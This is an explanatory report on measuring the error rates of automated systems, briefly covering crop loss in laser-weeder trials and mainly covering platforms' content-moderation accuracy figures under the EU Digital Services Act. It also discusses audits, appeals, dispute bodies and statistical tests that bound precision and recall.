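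Measuring crop loss takes less work with laser weeders. Untreated seedlings have no laser burns, so researchers can inspect marked crop plants straight after the pass, attribute each burn to the machine, and ignore natural deaths. If the machine burns 0.6% of the crop, a random sample of 500 plants has a 95% chance of including at least one burnt plant. If six plants in a sample of 1,000 are burnt, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 0.3% to 1.3%.

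This works only if the researchers know where every seedling stood. Besançon recalls watching the laser fire at spots where he could see no plant because the weeds were so small. If the laser destroyed a crop seedling of that size, nobody walking the row afterwards would notice. The inspection would also miss harm from wheels, and it works poorly for sprayers because herbicide injury can take days to appear and may resemble other stress. Measuring wheel damage and herbicide injury still requires the large comparison.

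A trial can reveal only the faults that appear in the conditions it includes, however many plants it follows. On a windy day in Wisconsin, Colquhoun's onions leaned over and the laser hit them on its way to the weeds, which the machine had identified correctly. The researchers texted Carbon Robotics, which corrected the software for the lean within five minutes. A trial on a calm day could have followed 11,400 onions and found nothing wrong. Carbon Robotics already had models of the crops in the Rutgers–Cornell trials, so those trials could not show what happens with an unfamiliar variety. A grower can check this on a test strip before a full pass.

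### Using the machine's own images

The LaserWeeder already keeps records that would help an auditor. According to Western Growers, these include the number of weeds seen, shot and skipped, the number of crop plants, and maps of weed density. In the Cornell trials, the machine gave a total for each plot as soon as it finished.

Sosnoskie used the word "shot" for those totals, which is more accurate than "killed" because a weed that grows back still counts. The totals omit weeds that the machine never recognised. They also include crop plants that it mistook for weeds and burned, so any arugula plants lost this way at Braga Fresh would have made the weeding look more productive.

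Saved photographs are more useful than totals because a person can check them. An expert can judge from a photograph taken before the shot, as far as the picture allows, whether the target was a weed. A photograph taken immediately afterwards shows where the beam landed. Regrowth takes longer to appear, but many fields need several passes, so the machine could photograph the same spot again a week or two later. The software would have to match positions to within a few millimetres to tell a surviving weed from a new one beside it.

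Photographs from above can extend hand counts over a much larger area, but they cannot replace them, because weeds hidden under leaves will not show however many photographs the machine takes. The researchers need to count surviving weeds by hand in a random sample of frames and compare the results with the photographs of the same frames. If they find 100 weeds by hand and 80 in the photographs, they should multiply the photographic count for the whole field by 1.25. They would have to repeat the comparison for each crop and growth stage, because larger leaves hide more weeds.

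The machine's software can change during a trial. Colquhoun's team found one day that the LaserWeeder was working nearly twice as fast. A grower in Texas had run six machines in onions all night, and Carbon Robotics had used data from them to update the others. A weed count two weeks after treatment may describe software that no machine still runs, so researchers should record the version used for each pass or ask the maker not to change it until the trial ends.

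### Crop, growth stage, dust and light

Lasers work best on very small weeds. Andreasen, Vlassi and Salehan (2024), in *Laser weeding of common weed species*, aimed a 50-watt laser at the growing points of young weeds. It worked best on a grass with one leaf and on broadleaf species with only their seed leaves. Braga Fresh's director of farming recommends weeding 7 to 10 days after germination, because later the weeds are too big to kill. A trial at the ideal stage therefore measures the machine's best performance, but a grower with one machine and many fields will reach some of them late. Researchers can measure the effect of this delay by deliberately treating some plots a week late.

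How the crop is planted can affect both errors. Wane and colleagues' software classes any plant above a certain size as lettuce and anything smaller as a weed. This suits a field planted with young lettuces that have a head start on the weeds. In a field sown with seed, where crop and weeds come up together, the same rule would spare large weeds and burn small crop plants.

Sunlight is a smaller problem for laser weeders than one might expect, because the machines carry their own lighting. Wane and colleagues' prototype works inside an opaque hood, which also protects people from the beam. Dust and smoke are harder to keep out. Wane and colleagues warn that they can interfere with the mirrors and lenses that steer some lasers, so the beam could miss even if the software identified every plant correctly. Rain can stop work, and Besançon remembers a Carbon Robotics operator hurrying to finish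 before it started.

A trial on one clear morning with clean lenses will miss most of this. Researchers should spread the plots across different times of day and weather, leave the lenses as dirty as they would be after a normal shift, and report the results for each condition separately. Results may also differ between regions. AUSVEG, the Australian vegetable growers' body, says that independent data on weed control, crop damage and costs under Australian conditions are lacking, although laser weeders are becoming more popular there. Early results from a trial in Victoria in spring 2025 suggest that applying a herbicide before the weeds emerge, then making two laser passes, can greatly reduce the number of weeds.

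## Reading the accuracy figures that platforms publish

Outsiders depend largely on the accuracy figures that social networks publish, because the companies hold the removed posts and the records of their decisions. They cannot check the results themselves, as a grower can by walking the field after a weeding machine has passed and counting what it missed. European Union law now requires some of the accuracy figures, but each platform calculates them in its own way, and several do not measure what their names suggest.

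### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states. A 2024 implementing regulation added a standard template that includes accuracy, precision and recall. Very large platforms have to complete it twice a year, and the first reports, covering July to December 2025, were due by the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025).

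Two other duties give outsiders something to compare the reports with. A platform must give the user a *statement of reasons* for each restriction (Article 17) and send a copy, without personal data, to a public database (Article 24(5)). Each very large platform must also pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37) and publish the result within three months of receiving it.

The Act does not define accuracy. It leaves open who decides whether a removal was right, what to count (posts, views or accounts), and which decisions to sample. It sets no sample size and requires no margin of error. Wei and colleagues warned in 2024, before the template took effect, that a duty this vague would allow deficient reporting.

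### The first standardised reports

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first standardised reports from eight large social media platforms and all 630 million statements of reasons that the platforms sent to the database in the same six months. The table gives the overall figures the platforms reported for their automated systems. The last column is calculated from the other three, as explained below.

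| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
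| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1.08% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

We learn little from Facebook's accuracy of 100%, because accuracy also counts every permitted post left alone as a correct decision. Suppose 1,500 of a million posts break the rules. With a recall of 52%, the system removes 780 of them and misses 720. With a precision of 96%, it also removes about 32 permitted posts. That makes 752 mistakes in a million decisions, an accuracy of 99.92%, which rounds to 100% even though the system missed nearly half the violations.

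Facebook's and Instagram's precision figures are also hard to reconcile with another publication by Meta, which owns both. The figures imply that 3% to 4% of automated removals were wrong. In its integrity report, Meta put mistakes at about 10% of removals for July to September 2025, which is half of the period the precision figures cover. The gap may exist because the integrity report is not limited to the EU or to automated decisions.

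### Working out which items a platform measured

The three measures are linked, so a reader can use them to work out what kind of items a platform must have tested. Let *A* be accuracy, *P* precision, *R* recall and *v* the share of items that break the rules. The missed violations are *v*(1 − *R*) of all items, and the wrongful removals are *vR*(1 − *P*) / *P*. Together they make up all the mistakes, 1 − *A*, so

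*v* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*) / *P*]

provided that all three figures describe the same items.

For X this gives about 75%, and for Pinterest about 74%. Violations do not make up three quarters of the posts on a social network, so these platforms probably measured their systems on items already singled out, such as posts that a classifier had flagged. Recall on such a set leaves out every violation that went unnoticed. YouTube's 99.96% recall for advertisements also appears to come from such a set, one in which most of the advertisements broke the rules.

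Snapchat reported a precision of 94%, a recall of 95% and an accuracy of 84%. These figures cannot all describe the same items, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 1 / (1/*P* + 1/*R* − 1), or 89.6%. Rounding is too small to explain the difference. The figures may be averages over several tools or countries, since averaged ratios need not obey this limit. Snapchat's owner, Snap, replaced its report of 27 February 2026 with a second version on 1 April, according to its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026), so anyone quoting the figures should note which version they used.

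The method gives only an upper bound on *v* for Facebook and Instagram, which seem to have rounded to two decimal places. LinkedIn's 7% could be anything from about 3% to 11%. A plausible value of *v* also does not prove that a platform measured well.

### YouTube's recall of 0.15%

If YouTube's three figures for user content describe the same items, about 10,800 of every million items break the rules. The automated system removes 16 of these, along with two or three permitted items, and leaves the other rule-breaking items up. A system that removed nothing would make about 14 more mistakes per million items, and its accuracy would still be 98.92%.

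Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, states that automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content that YouTube acts on, and that moderators may then confirm the decision. This conflicts with a literal reading of YouTube's tiny recall figure, which would mean that its automated moderation of user content does almost nothing. If recall counts only what the machine removed without a person's involvement, the figure could instead mean that people confirm nearly everything the machine finds.

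There is evidence against that explanation too. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube's report attributes a much larger share of its actions to automation alone than its database records do. The implied volumes are also hard to believe. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative. If automation alone took half of them, then at a precision of 86.35%, about 12.9 million would be correct. If those were only 0.15% of all violations, YouTube would have had 8.6 billion violating items in six months, out of some 800 billion items in total. That total works out to more than four billion new videos, comments and other items a day.

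The recall figure therefore probably covers a different set of decisions from the 30 million actions, or contains an error. YouTube also gave ranges where the template asks for averages, so the single values in the table may not correspond exactly to one another. Until YouTube publishes its definition, readers should not quote the 0.15% as the share of violations its system catches or the 98.92% as a sign that the system works.

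### TikTok's 2.5 million wrongful removals

TikTok's precision of 97.6% is much higher than YouTube's 86.35%, but even a small error rate produces many mistakes at TikTok's volume. TikTok reported removing about 112 million videos, comments and other items in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content before any person had reviewed it, or about 105 million removals. If 2.4% of those were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

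The reliability of this estimate depends on how TikTok calculated the 97.6%. Global Dating Insights describes it as the share of automated decisions that TikTok confirmed as correct "upon subsequent checks". If reviewers rechecked a random sample, 2.5 million is a fair estimate, subject to the reviewers' own mistakes. If TikTok mainly checked decisions after complaints, every uncontested removal counts as correct, and the true number is higher than 2.5 million.

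TikTok entered 93.8% as its recall, but the same number is the share of violating content that its machines handled without a person, which measures automation. Violating videos that neither the machines nor the moderators found are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so TikTok's recall in the usual sense remains unknown. The calculation above supports this reading, because it implies that about 96% of the items behind TikTok's figures broke the rules, as one would expect if most of them were content TikTok had removed.

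The estimated number of wrongful actions also depends on which volume is used. TikTok's report lists 259 million own-initiative actions for breaches of its terms, compared with 112 million removals. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Danish government centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, reports that more than half of TikTok's actions only limit how widely content spreads. If the same automation share and precision applied to all 259 million actions, about 5.8 million would be wrongful. But wrongly limiting a video's reach is a different harm from wrongly deleting it, so the two should be counted separately.

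Comparisons with earlier periods are even riskier. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%, which implies about 220,000 wrongful removals. The later report's figures imply about 2.5 million, and an error rate three times as high. The increase could come entirely from a change in what TikTok counted, because the later total includes advertisements, shop listings and, for the first time in these reports, comments.

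### Five indicators from one company

Google's report on the first half of 2025, the last before the template, gives a different indicator for almost every service.

| Service | What Google reported | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 88% of automated decisions were right | How the mistakes divide between wrongful and missed actions |
| YouTube | 0.14% to 0.15% of views in the second quarter were of violating videos | Wrongful removals |
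| User reviews on Google Play | Precision of at least 90% when the model was launched | Any change since the launch |
| Spam in Google Search | Precision of about 99% | Spam the system missed |
| Advertisements | People overturned 0.17% of fully automated decisions | Wrongful decisions that nobody reviewed |

Google argues that YouTube's *Violative View Rate* is a good indication of how well its automated systems protect users, because those systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content. Reviewers judge a random sample of views, so the rate is a sound estimate of how much violating material people see. But it doesn't measure wrongful removals, and it would fall to zero if YouTube deleted every video.

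The figure for Google Maps comes with the best description of a method. Reviewers judged a random sample of all user contributions, including those the system had left alone, and Google published a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%. The width of that interval suggests a sample of only about 135 contributions, but readers can tell what Google measured and how uncertain the result is. They can learn less from the figures in the later template, which are given as exact decimals. The Google Maps figure is also lower than nearly all of those in the template, perhaps partly because a random sample of all contributions includes difficult cases.

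### Languages

Google also gave the Maps figure for each language. Accuracy was 94% in Greek and Norwegian, 76% in Irish and 72% in Maltese. The Maltese interval, 64% to 79%, lies entirely below the Greek one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But Google Maps listed no moderators for Irish or Maltese, and Google notes that its reviewers sometimes use translation tools. Reviewer error may therefore account for some of the apparent mistakes in those languages.

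Half of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied did not provide the required breakdown by language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. (Elsewhere the paper places LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country, which contradicts its own count.)

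Snapchat reported accuracy by country instead of by language, explaining that it does not generally track the language of content and that some content has none. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that Pinterest left out figures by language because its content is mostly pictures. Both difficulties are real, but country is a poor substitute for language. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so a system could fail badly in one of them and still have a respectable average.

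A complete table can also be misleading. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for every official language, but the Danish centre found that they list moderators for only 23 of the 24, with one for Maltese, two for Latvian and three for Estonian. Meta may have used translators or outside reviewers to establish the right answers. If it did not, the figures for the smallest languages depend on the judgement of one or two people.

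### Reports that contradict the database

According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the new template for transparency reports uses the same categories as the public database so that people can compare the two on a large scale. The counts in the reports and the database should match. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms.

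| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.3 million | 49.0 million |
| YouTube, user content | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
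| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

Labelling explains part of Snapchat's gap. Its database records attribute 1.76 million actions to outside notices of illegal content, whereas its report lists 2,961. But even if all 1.76 million were own-initiative actions, the database would hold about 2.45 million such actions by Snapchat, compared with 19.8 million in the report.

X submits statements only about illegal content, although Article 17 also covers breaches of a platform's own terms. It sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its records arrived about a month or more after the decision. X also reported making nearly all of these decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Its transparency report was among the most complete of the eight, and the researchers suspect that separate teams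 prepare the report and the statements.

Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but did not mark any database records as fully automated. An auditor therefore could not identify Facebook's automated removals in the database to measure their precision.

Platforms also report many decisions under vague categories. In the eight reports, the Danish centre counted about 240 million decisions that platforms had filed under some form of "other", including 91% of Snapchat's and 70% of Facebook's. Nobody can tell from these entries whether a system made most of its mistakes on nudity, hate speech or fake accounts.

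Even a complete and consistent database could not confirm a platform's precision. It holds details about each action but neither the post nor a link to it, so nobody can use it to judge whether a removal was right. It also omits posts that the platform left up, so it cannot reveal missed violations. Outsiders can use it to check counts, delays and labels, but they need other evidence of mistakes, such as users' appeals. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

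### What the independent auditors found

Unlike researchers, auditors can ask for the removed posts, draw their own random samples and recalculate a platform's figures. Their published opinions contain little information about how often they do this.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 2025 audits of 21 platforms and two search engines. Nineteen of the 23 received a negative overall opinion, but a single negative finding is enough to produce one. Only 6% of the auditors' opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier.

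In its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google objects to this "binary standard". Its auditor, EY, found that Google's five services complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%, but gave all five a negative overall opinion. Google also says that a negative finding can come from an isolated event or a fault it has already fixed. In one case, EY gave YouTube a negative finding under a code of conduct on hate speech because YouTube had handled two notices too slowly. The objection is fair when applied to the overall opinions, and readers will learn more from the findings on each obligation.

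On moderation, the auditors most often criticised how platforms inform people who report illegal content of the resulting decisions. The share of negative opinions on that obligation rose from 15% to 43%. The share for statements of reasons fell from 26% to 5%, although many statements still lacked a legal reference or did not mention automation.

Opinions on transparency reporting also improved, with negative opinions falling from 31% to 22% for the general reporting duty in Article 15 and from 31% to 14% for Article 42(2), which requires the breakdown by language. But the auditors described some of the same faults that Trujillo and colleagues later found from outside the companies. Some reports lacked accuracy and error indicators, or did not match the company's internal data. Some platforms had not documented how they calculated their figures. Others monitored only part of the process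 that sends records to the public database, so some records went missing and others arrived twice.

A platform can receive a positive audit opinion even if its indicators reveal little and some of its records are faulty. EY found that YouTube complied with Article 42(2) "in all material respects" between June 2024 and May 2025, while recommending that it report by official language in future. The obligation is to publish the indicators, and a platform can meet it with uninformative ones. EY treated an error of more than 5% as a material failure. If it applied that threshold to the 52 million records YouTube sent to the database in the second half of 2025, up to 2.6 million could be faulty without affecting the opinion.

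In a starker case, according to KPMG, X's auditor gave it no negative opinion on any individual obligation, although X has sent the database only statements about illegal content since the database opened. KPMG also found that the audit reports did not consistently disclose how the auditors had tested each obligation. A reader often cannot tell whether an auditor examined actual decisions or only the company's decision-making procedures.

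EY asked YouTube to add the language breakdown by 27 February 2026, when the first standardised reports were due. YouTube's report for that deadline gave the figures by country. The next reports, covering the first half of 2026, came out in August. The European Commission links to new ones from Google, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X. Before comparing them with the first set, a reader should check whether the platform has changed its definitions and whether its accuracy, precision and recall figures could all describe the same set of items.

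## Testing a claimed error rate against appeals

Appeals provide evidence of mistakes regardless of which decisions a platform chooses to audit. The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. That percentage covers only appealed decisions, so it is not an overall error rate. But the number of reversals sets a minimum on the number of mistakes, which can be high enough to show that a platform missed its target.

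### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 40,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 20,000 of the wrongful removals and 20,000 of the correct ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The platform then reverses 50% of the appealed removals, although only 4% of all removals were wrong. If users appealed another 60,000 correct removals, the reversal rate would drop to 20% without any change in moderation. Dividing the 20,000 reversals by the million removals gives 2%, which is too low because users never appealed half of the wrongful removals.

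Using appeals to test a claimed error rate introduces verification bias, because only contested removals get a second look. People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Someone who earns a living from a channel has more reason to appeal than someone who lost a one-line comment.

The reversal rates that platforms report vary too much to be error rates. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the complaints that very large platforms decided in the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed the outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to "a self-graded error rate", but SHEIN is unlikely to get nearly all its decisions wrong. Its sellers may appeal only when they have a strong case. YouTube's low rate could mean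 that it makes few mistakes, that its reviewers are strict, or that many of its users file hopeless complaints. YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, which gives some support to the last explanation.

### A minimum number of wrongful removals

Agarwal and colleagues use the number of reversals instead of the rate. If a platform restores 47,000 posts because it should not have removed them, it made at least 47,000 mistakes, however many other users never appealed. Their paper is theoretical and contains no data from any platform. They all work at Meta, so they have an interest in how outsiders judge platforms, but anyone can check the algebra.

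The test uses four quantities:

- *D* is the number of automated removals in the slice.
- *R* is the number of those removals that the platform reversed after an appeal.
- *b* is the error budget, the largest share of wrongful removals that the platform's target allows. A precision target of 97% means a budget of 3%.
- *ε* is the largest share of the reversals that might not be genuine admissions of a mistake.

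The platform has missed its target if

(1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D* > *b*.

In the paper's example, a platform with an error budget (*b*) of 3% removes a million posts (*D*) and reverses 47,000 of the removals (*R*). If every reversal was justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The budget allows 30,000 mistakes, so the platform could have stayed within it only if at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were unjustified. This break-even share is 1 − *bD*/*R*. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing it so that readers can judge whether so many reversals could have been unjustified.

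The conclusion depends on five conditions.

| Condition | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| Every reversal in the count belongs to a removal in the slice | The count includes appeals against last quarter's removals |
| Each removal counts only once | The appeals log has two entries for the same post |
| The appeal reviewer uses the same evidence, rules and standard of proof as the original decision | The user supplies new context, or reviewers restore posts whenever they are in doubt |
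| A reversal means that the removal broke the platform's own standard | The reviewer misreads the rule or restores the post as a gesture of goodwill |
| The platform fixed the target in advance, for this particular set of removals | The target is a long-run average or an aspiration |

A mismatch between the removals and the reversals is the most likely cause of a false finding, so an auditor should rule it out first. The auditor can allow for new evidence and mistaken reversals by choosing a higher *ε*. A post restored because the rules changed does not show that its removal was a mistake, which would apply to any old posts Facebook restored after lifting its general ban on the word "shahid". The test judges removals by the platform's own rules, so it cannot show that a rule is bad.

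An auditor can measure *ε* by having reviewers judge a random sample of successful appeals again, without telling them the outcome. If they found that 60 of 300 reversals were unjustified, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 25%. Even at that upper limit, 35,250 of the 47,000 reversals would be justified, which is still more than 30,000.

The test works even if the people who appeal are not typical. If fewer people appeal, *R* and the minimum are lower, but the minimum still holds. The auditor can also check the count of reversals every day, because it can only rise towards the final total. With random samples, repeated attempts increase the chance of a misleading result. EU users have six months to complain, but a platform heading for 47,000 reversals would exceed its budget of 30,000 once 64% of them had arrived, and one heading for 150,000 would exceed it after 20%.

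### When the test finds nothing

A bad system can easily pass this test. The table shows how many of the wrongful removals must be reversed for the test to detect a breach of a 3% budget, assuming that every reversal is correct.

| True share of removals that were wrong | Share of wrongful removals that users must get reversed |
|---|---|
| 4% | more than 75% |
| 6% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 30% |
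| 30% | more than 10% |

If a tenth of removals are wrong and a quarter of the affected users appeal and win, reversals amount to 2.5% of removals, so the test finds no contradiction with an error budget of 3%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want auditors to report "no contradiction detected" rather than a clean result. If users can appeal against only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed that budget, and the auditor should call the slice uninformative. The test also gives less protection to groups of users who rarely appeal.

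A platform can pass this test by granting fewer appeals. In the example, refusing 20,000 of the 47,000 successful appeals would cut reversals to 2.7% of removals, just within the budget. The platform would have made as many wrongful removals but corrected fewer. Hiding the appeal form or suspending people who complain often could have the same effect. An auditor should therefore ask for an explanation whenever reversals fall.

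Appeal reviewers can also misapply a rule in the same way the machine does. If a classifier removes every medical picture of a breast and the reviewers believe the rules require this, they will reject the appeals and *R* will stay low. Auditors with the same training would miss the mistake too.

### What outside bodies find

Users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. The body's decisions do not bind the platform, but they provide outside evidence about appeals that the platform refused. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes,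 about 12,400 of them within its scope.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Content removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

The centre decided another 7,378 disputes in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Including these, users won 88% of all decisions, but the defaults are evidence of poor cooperation rather than poor moderation. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram, so the cases the centre could examine may be unusual.

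The same distinction probably explains two conflicting figures for the centre's first months. The centre overruled platforms in around two thirds of the cases it could examine, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), whereas Tech Policy Press put the share at over three quarters of about 1,500 decisions. YouTube argued at the time that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

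Other bodies have similar gaps. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Eder, Russo and colleagues work for either User Rights or Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. Where User Rights had expected a platform to supply the content it had restricted, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. A smaller body, CEAH, concluded 165 proceedings, and the platform conceded at the start in 16 of them. The European Commission counted more than 1,800 disputes before such bodies in the first half of 2025, and the bodies overruled the platform in 52% of the cases they closed.

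These percentages don't measure a platform's error rate, because people choose which disputes to bring. Three campaign groups supplied nearly half of the cases about content left up that Appeals Centre Europe examined, and the centre overruled the platform in 68% of them. The counts are also too small to set a useful minimum for the error rate. In a year, the centre overruled 187 of Facebook's removals after seeing the content, while Facebook reported about 172 million actions on its own initiative in six months.

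The outside bodies can't measure *ε* either, because it concerns appeals that the platform granted. A user who got a post back has nothing left to dispute, so these bodies mostly see appeals that the platform refused. Their findings do show that a platform's own count of reversals can leave out many wrongful removals. An auditor could measure how many by sending an outside body a random sample of refused appeals, with the content attached.

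### A ceiling on recall

User reports set a similar limit on recall. If a user reports a post that the system left up, and the platform then removes it under the same rule and on the same evidence, the platform has admitted a missed action. Let *C* be the number of such posts, *T* the number of right removals, and *δ* the largest share of the confirmed reports that might not be genuine misses. Then

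recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + (1 − *δ*) × *C*).

Agarwal and colleagues suppose that users' reports confirm 140,000 misses on the platform that removed a million posts. The auditor does not know *T*, but it is at most a million, which would mean every removal was right. If every confirmed report was genuine, recall is therefore at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 87.72%. More information about wrongful removals lowers this limit only slightly.

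| What the auditor assumes about the removals | Most that could be right | Ceiling on recall |
|---|---|---|
| All of them were right | 1,000,000 | 87.72% |
| An audit puts precision at no more than 98.76% | 987,600 | 87.58% |
| The 47,000 that the platform reversed were wrong | 953,000 | 87.19% |

A platform with a recall target of 95% would have fallen short of it in all three cases. As a rule of thumb, a platform falls short of that target once confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of removals. With 140,000 misses, the finding would hold if at least 38% of them were genuine.

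The auditor has to use the highest plausible value of *T* in the formula, not the best estimate. Suppose a system makes 100 removals, all correct, and misses five posts. Its recall is 100 out of 105, or 95.2%. An audit that wrongly estimated its precision at 95% would put the ceiling on recall at 95 out of 100, or 95%, which is below the true figure.

The ceiling applies even if few people report posts, but it requires a complete count of removals. Platforms often have several systems that remove the same kind of content. If a second system had removed another 400,000 violating posts from the slice, the true ceiling in the example would be 90.9%. Recall can also fall even when the classifier has not changed. If a large spam campaign ends, the classifier has far fewer easy posts to remove but still misses the difficult ones. The auditor should therefore check whether a breach coincided with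 a fall in the number of removals.

The true recall may be far below the ceiling, because *C* includes only the misses that the platform admits. HateAid's *Rights without Reach* (2025) followed 301 items that the campaign group had reported as illegal to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. The group made 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to four outside bodies. Even after it had used every remedy, the platforms removed only about half of the reported content, according to the German summary, *Recht ohne Reichweite*. HateAid chose the items and judged them against the law, so the result does not measure the platforms' recall under their own rules. But content that stayed up would not count towards *C*, however clearly it broke those rules.

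### Targets that nobody has to set

Both tests need a target, but no EU rule requires a platform to declare one in advance. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how accurate their automated systems were, but without a declared target, neither test can show that a platform fell short.

The Act also lets platforms define accuracy as the share of removals they did not reverse on appeal. The platform in the example would then report an accuracy of 95.3%. Comparing that figure with the number of reversals would be pointless, because both come from the same records. If the platform had rejected 20,000 of the appeals it granted, its reported accuracy would have risen to 97.3%.

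Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target error rate for each slice before the period begins. Afterwards, platforms would publish the numbers of removals, removals open to appeal, reversals and confirmed misses. The researchers acknowledge that a platform might choose an easy target to protect itself. If the target were 10%, the 47,000 reversals would not prove a breach. They suggest requiring platforms to publish the targets they use internally and to explain any change. An easy target would also leave more slices in which the test could never find a breach, and outsiders could see how many there were.

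### Comparing appeals with an audit

Agarwal and colleagues first built their test to compare the reversals with the platform's own audit when there is no target, but found that this comparison does not detect bad moderation. It only shows whether the platform's figures conflict. For example, the earlier sample of 3,600 removals had 86 errors, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 2.94%, or 29,400 of a million removals. If the platform has reversed 47,000, that conflicts with its audit.

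If the conditions hold, the number of genuine reversals can't exceed the number of wrongful removals, so an alarm means that the true number of wrongful removals is also above the audit's upper limit. With a sound audit, this happens at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the system's error rate. If the platform's true error rate rose to 10%, a sound audit of 3,600 removals would find about 360 errors and give an upper limit of about 110,000 wrongful removals. There would be only 100,000 to reverse, so the alarm wouldn't go off even if users got all of them reversed.

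When the alarm does go off, the likely causes are a biased sample, lenient audit reviewers, or reversals of other removals. These are worth finding, but they are faults in the measurement. A target set in advance avoids this problem because it does not rise as moderation gets worse. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, comparing reversals with the audit's best estimate instead of its upper limit makes the alarm more sensitive. But that alarm, too, can go off only when the audit's figure is below the true error rate, and a well-run audit's best estimate is too low about half the time.

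TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 illustrate a possible conflict between a claimed error rate and appeals. Its claimed precision of 97.6%, applied to all 259 million actions it took on its own initiative, would mean about 6.2 million mistakes. By Maynard's tally, it reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million. The claimed precision therefore appears too high, but the two counts may not cover the same decisions. The precision figure covers only automated decisions, while users may also have complained about human decisions, posts that TikTok left up, or actions from before July. The tally also includes partial reversals. If more than about 13% of the reversals should be excluded for such reasons, the conflict would disappear. TikTok could resolve the question by publishing how many of its automated actions from that period it later reversed.

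### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

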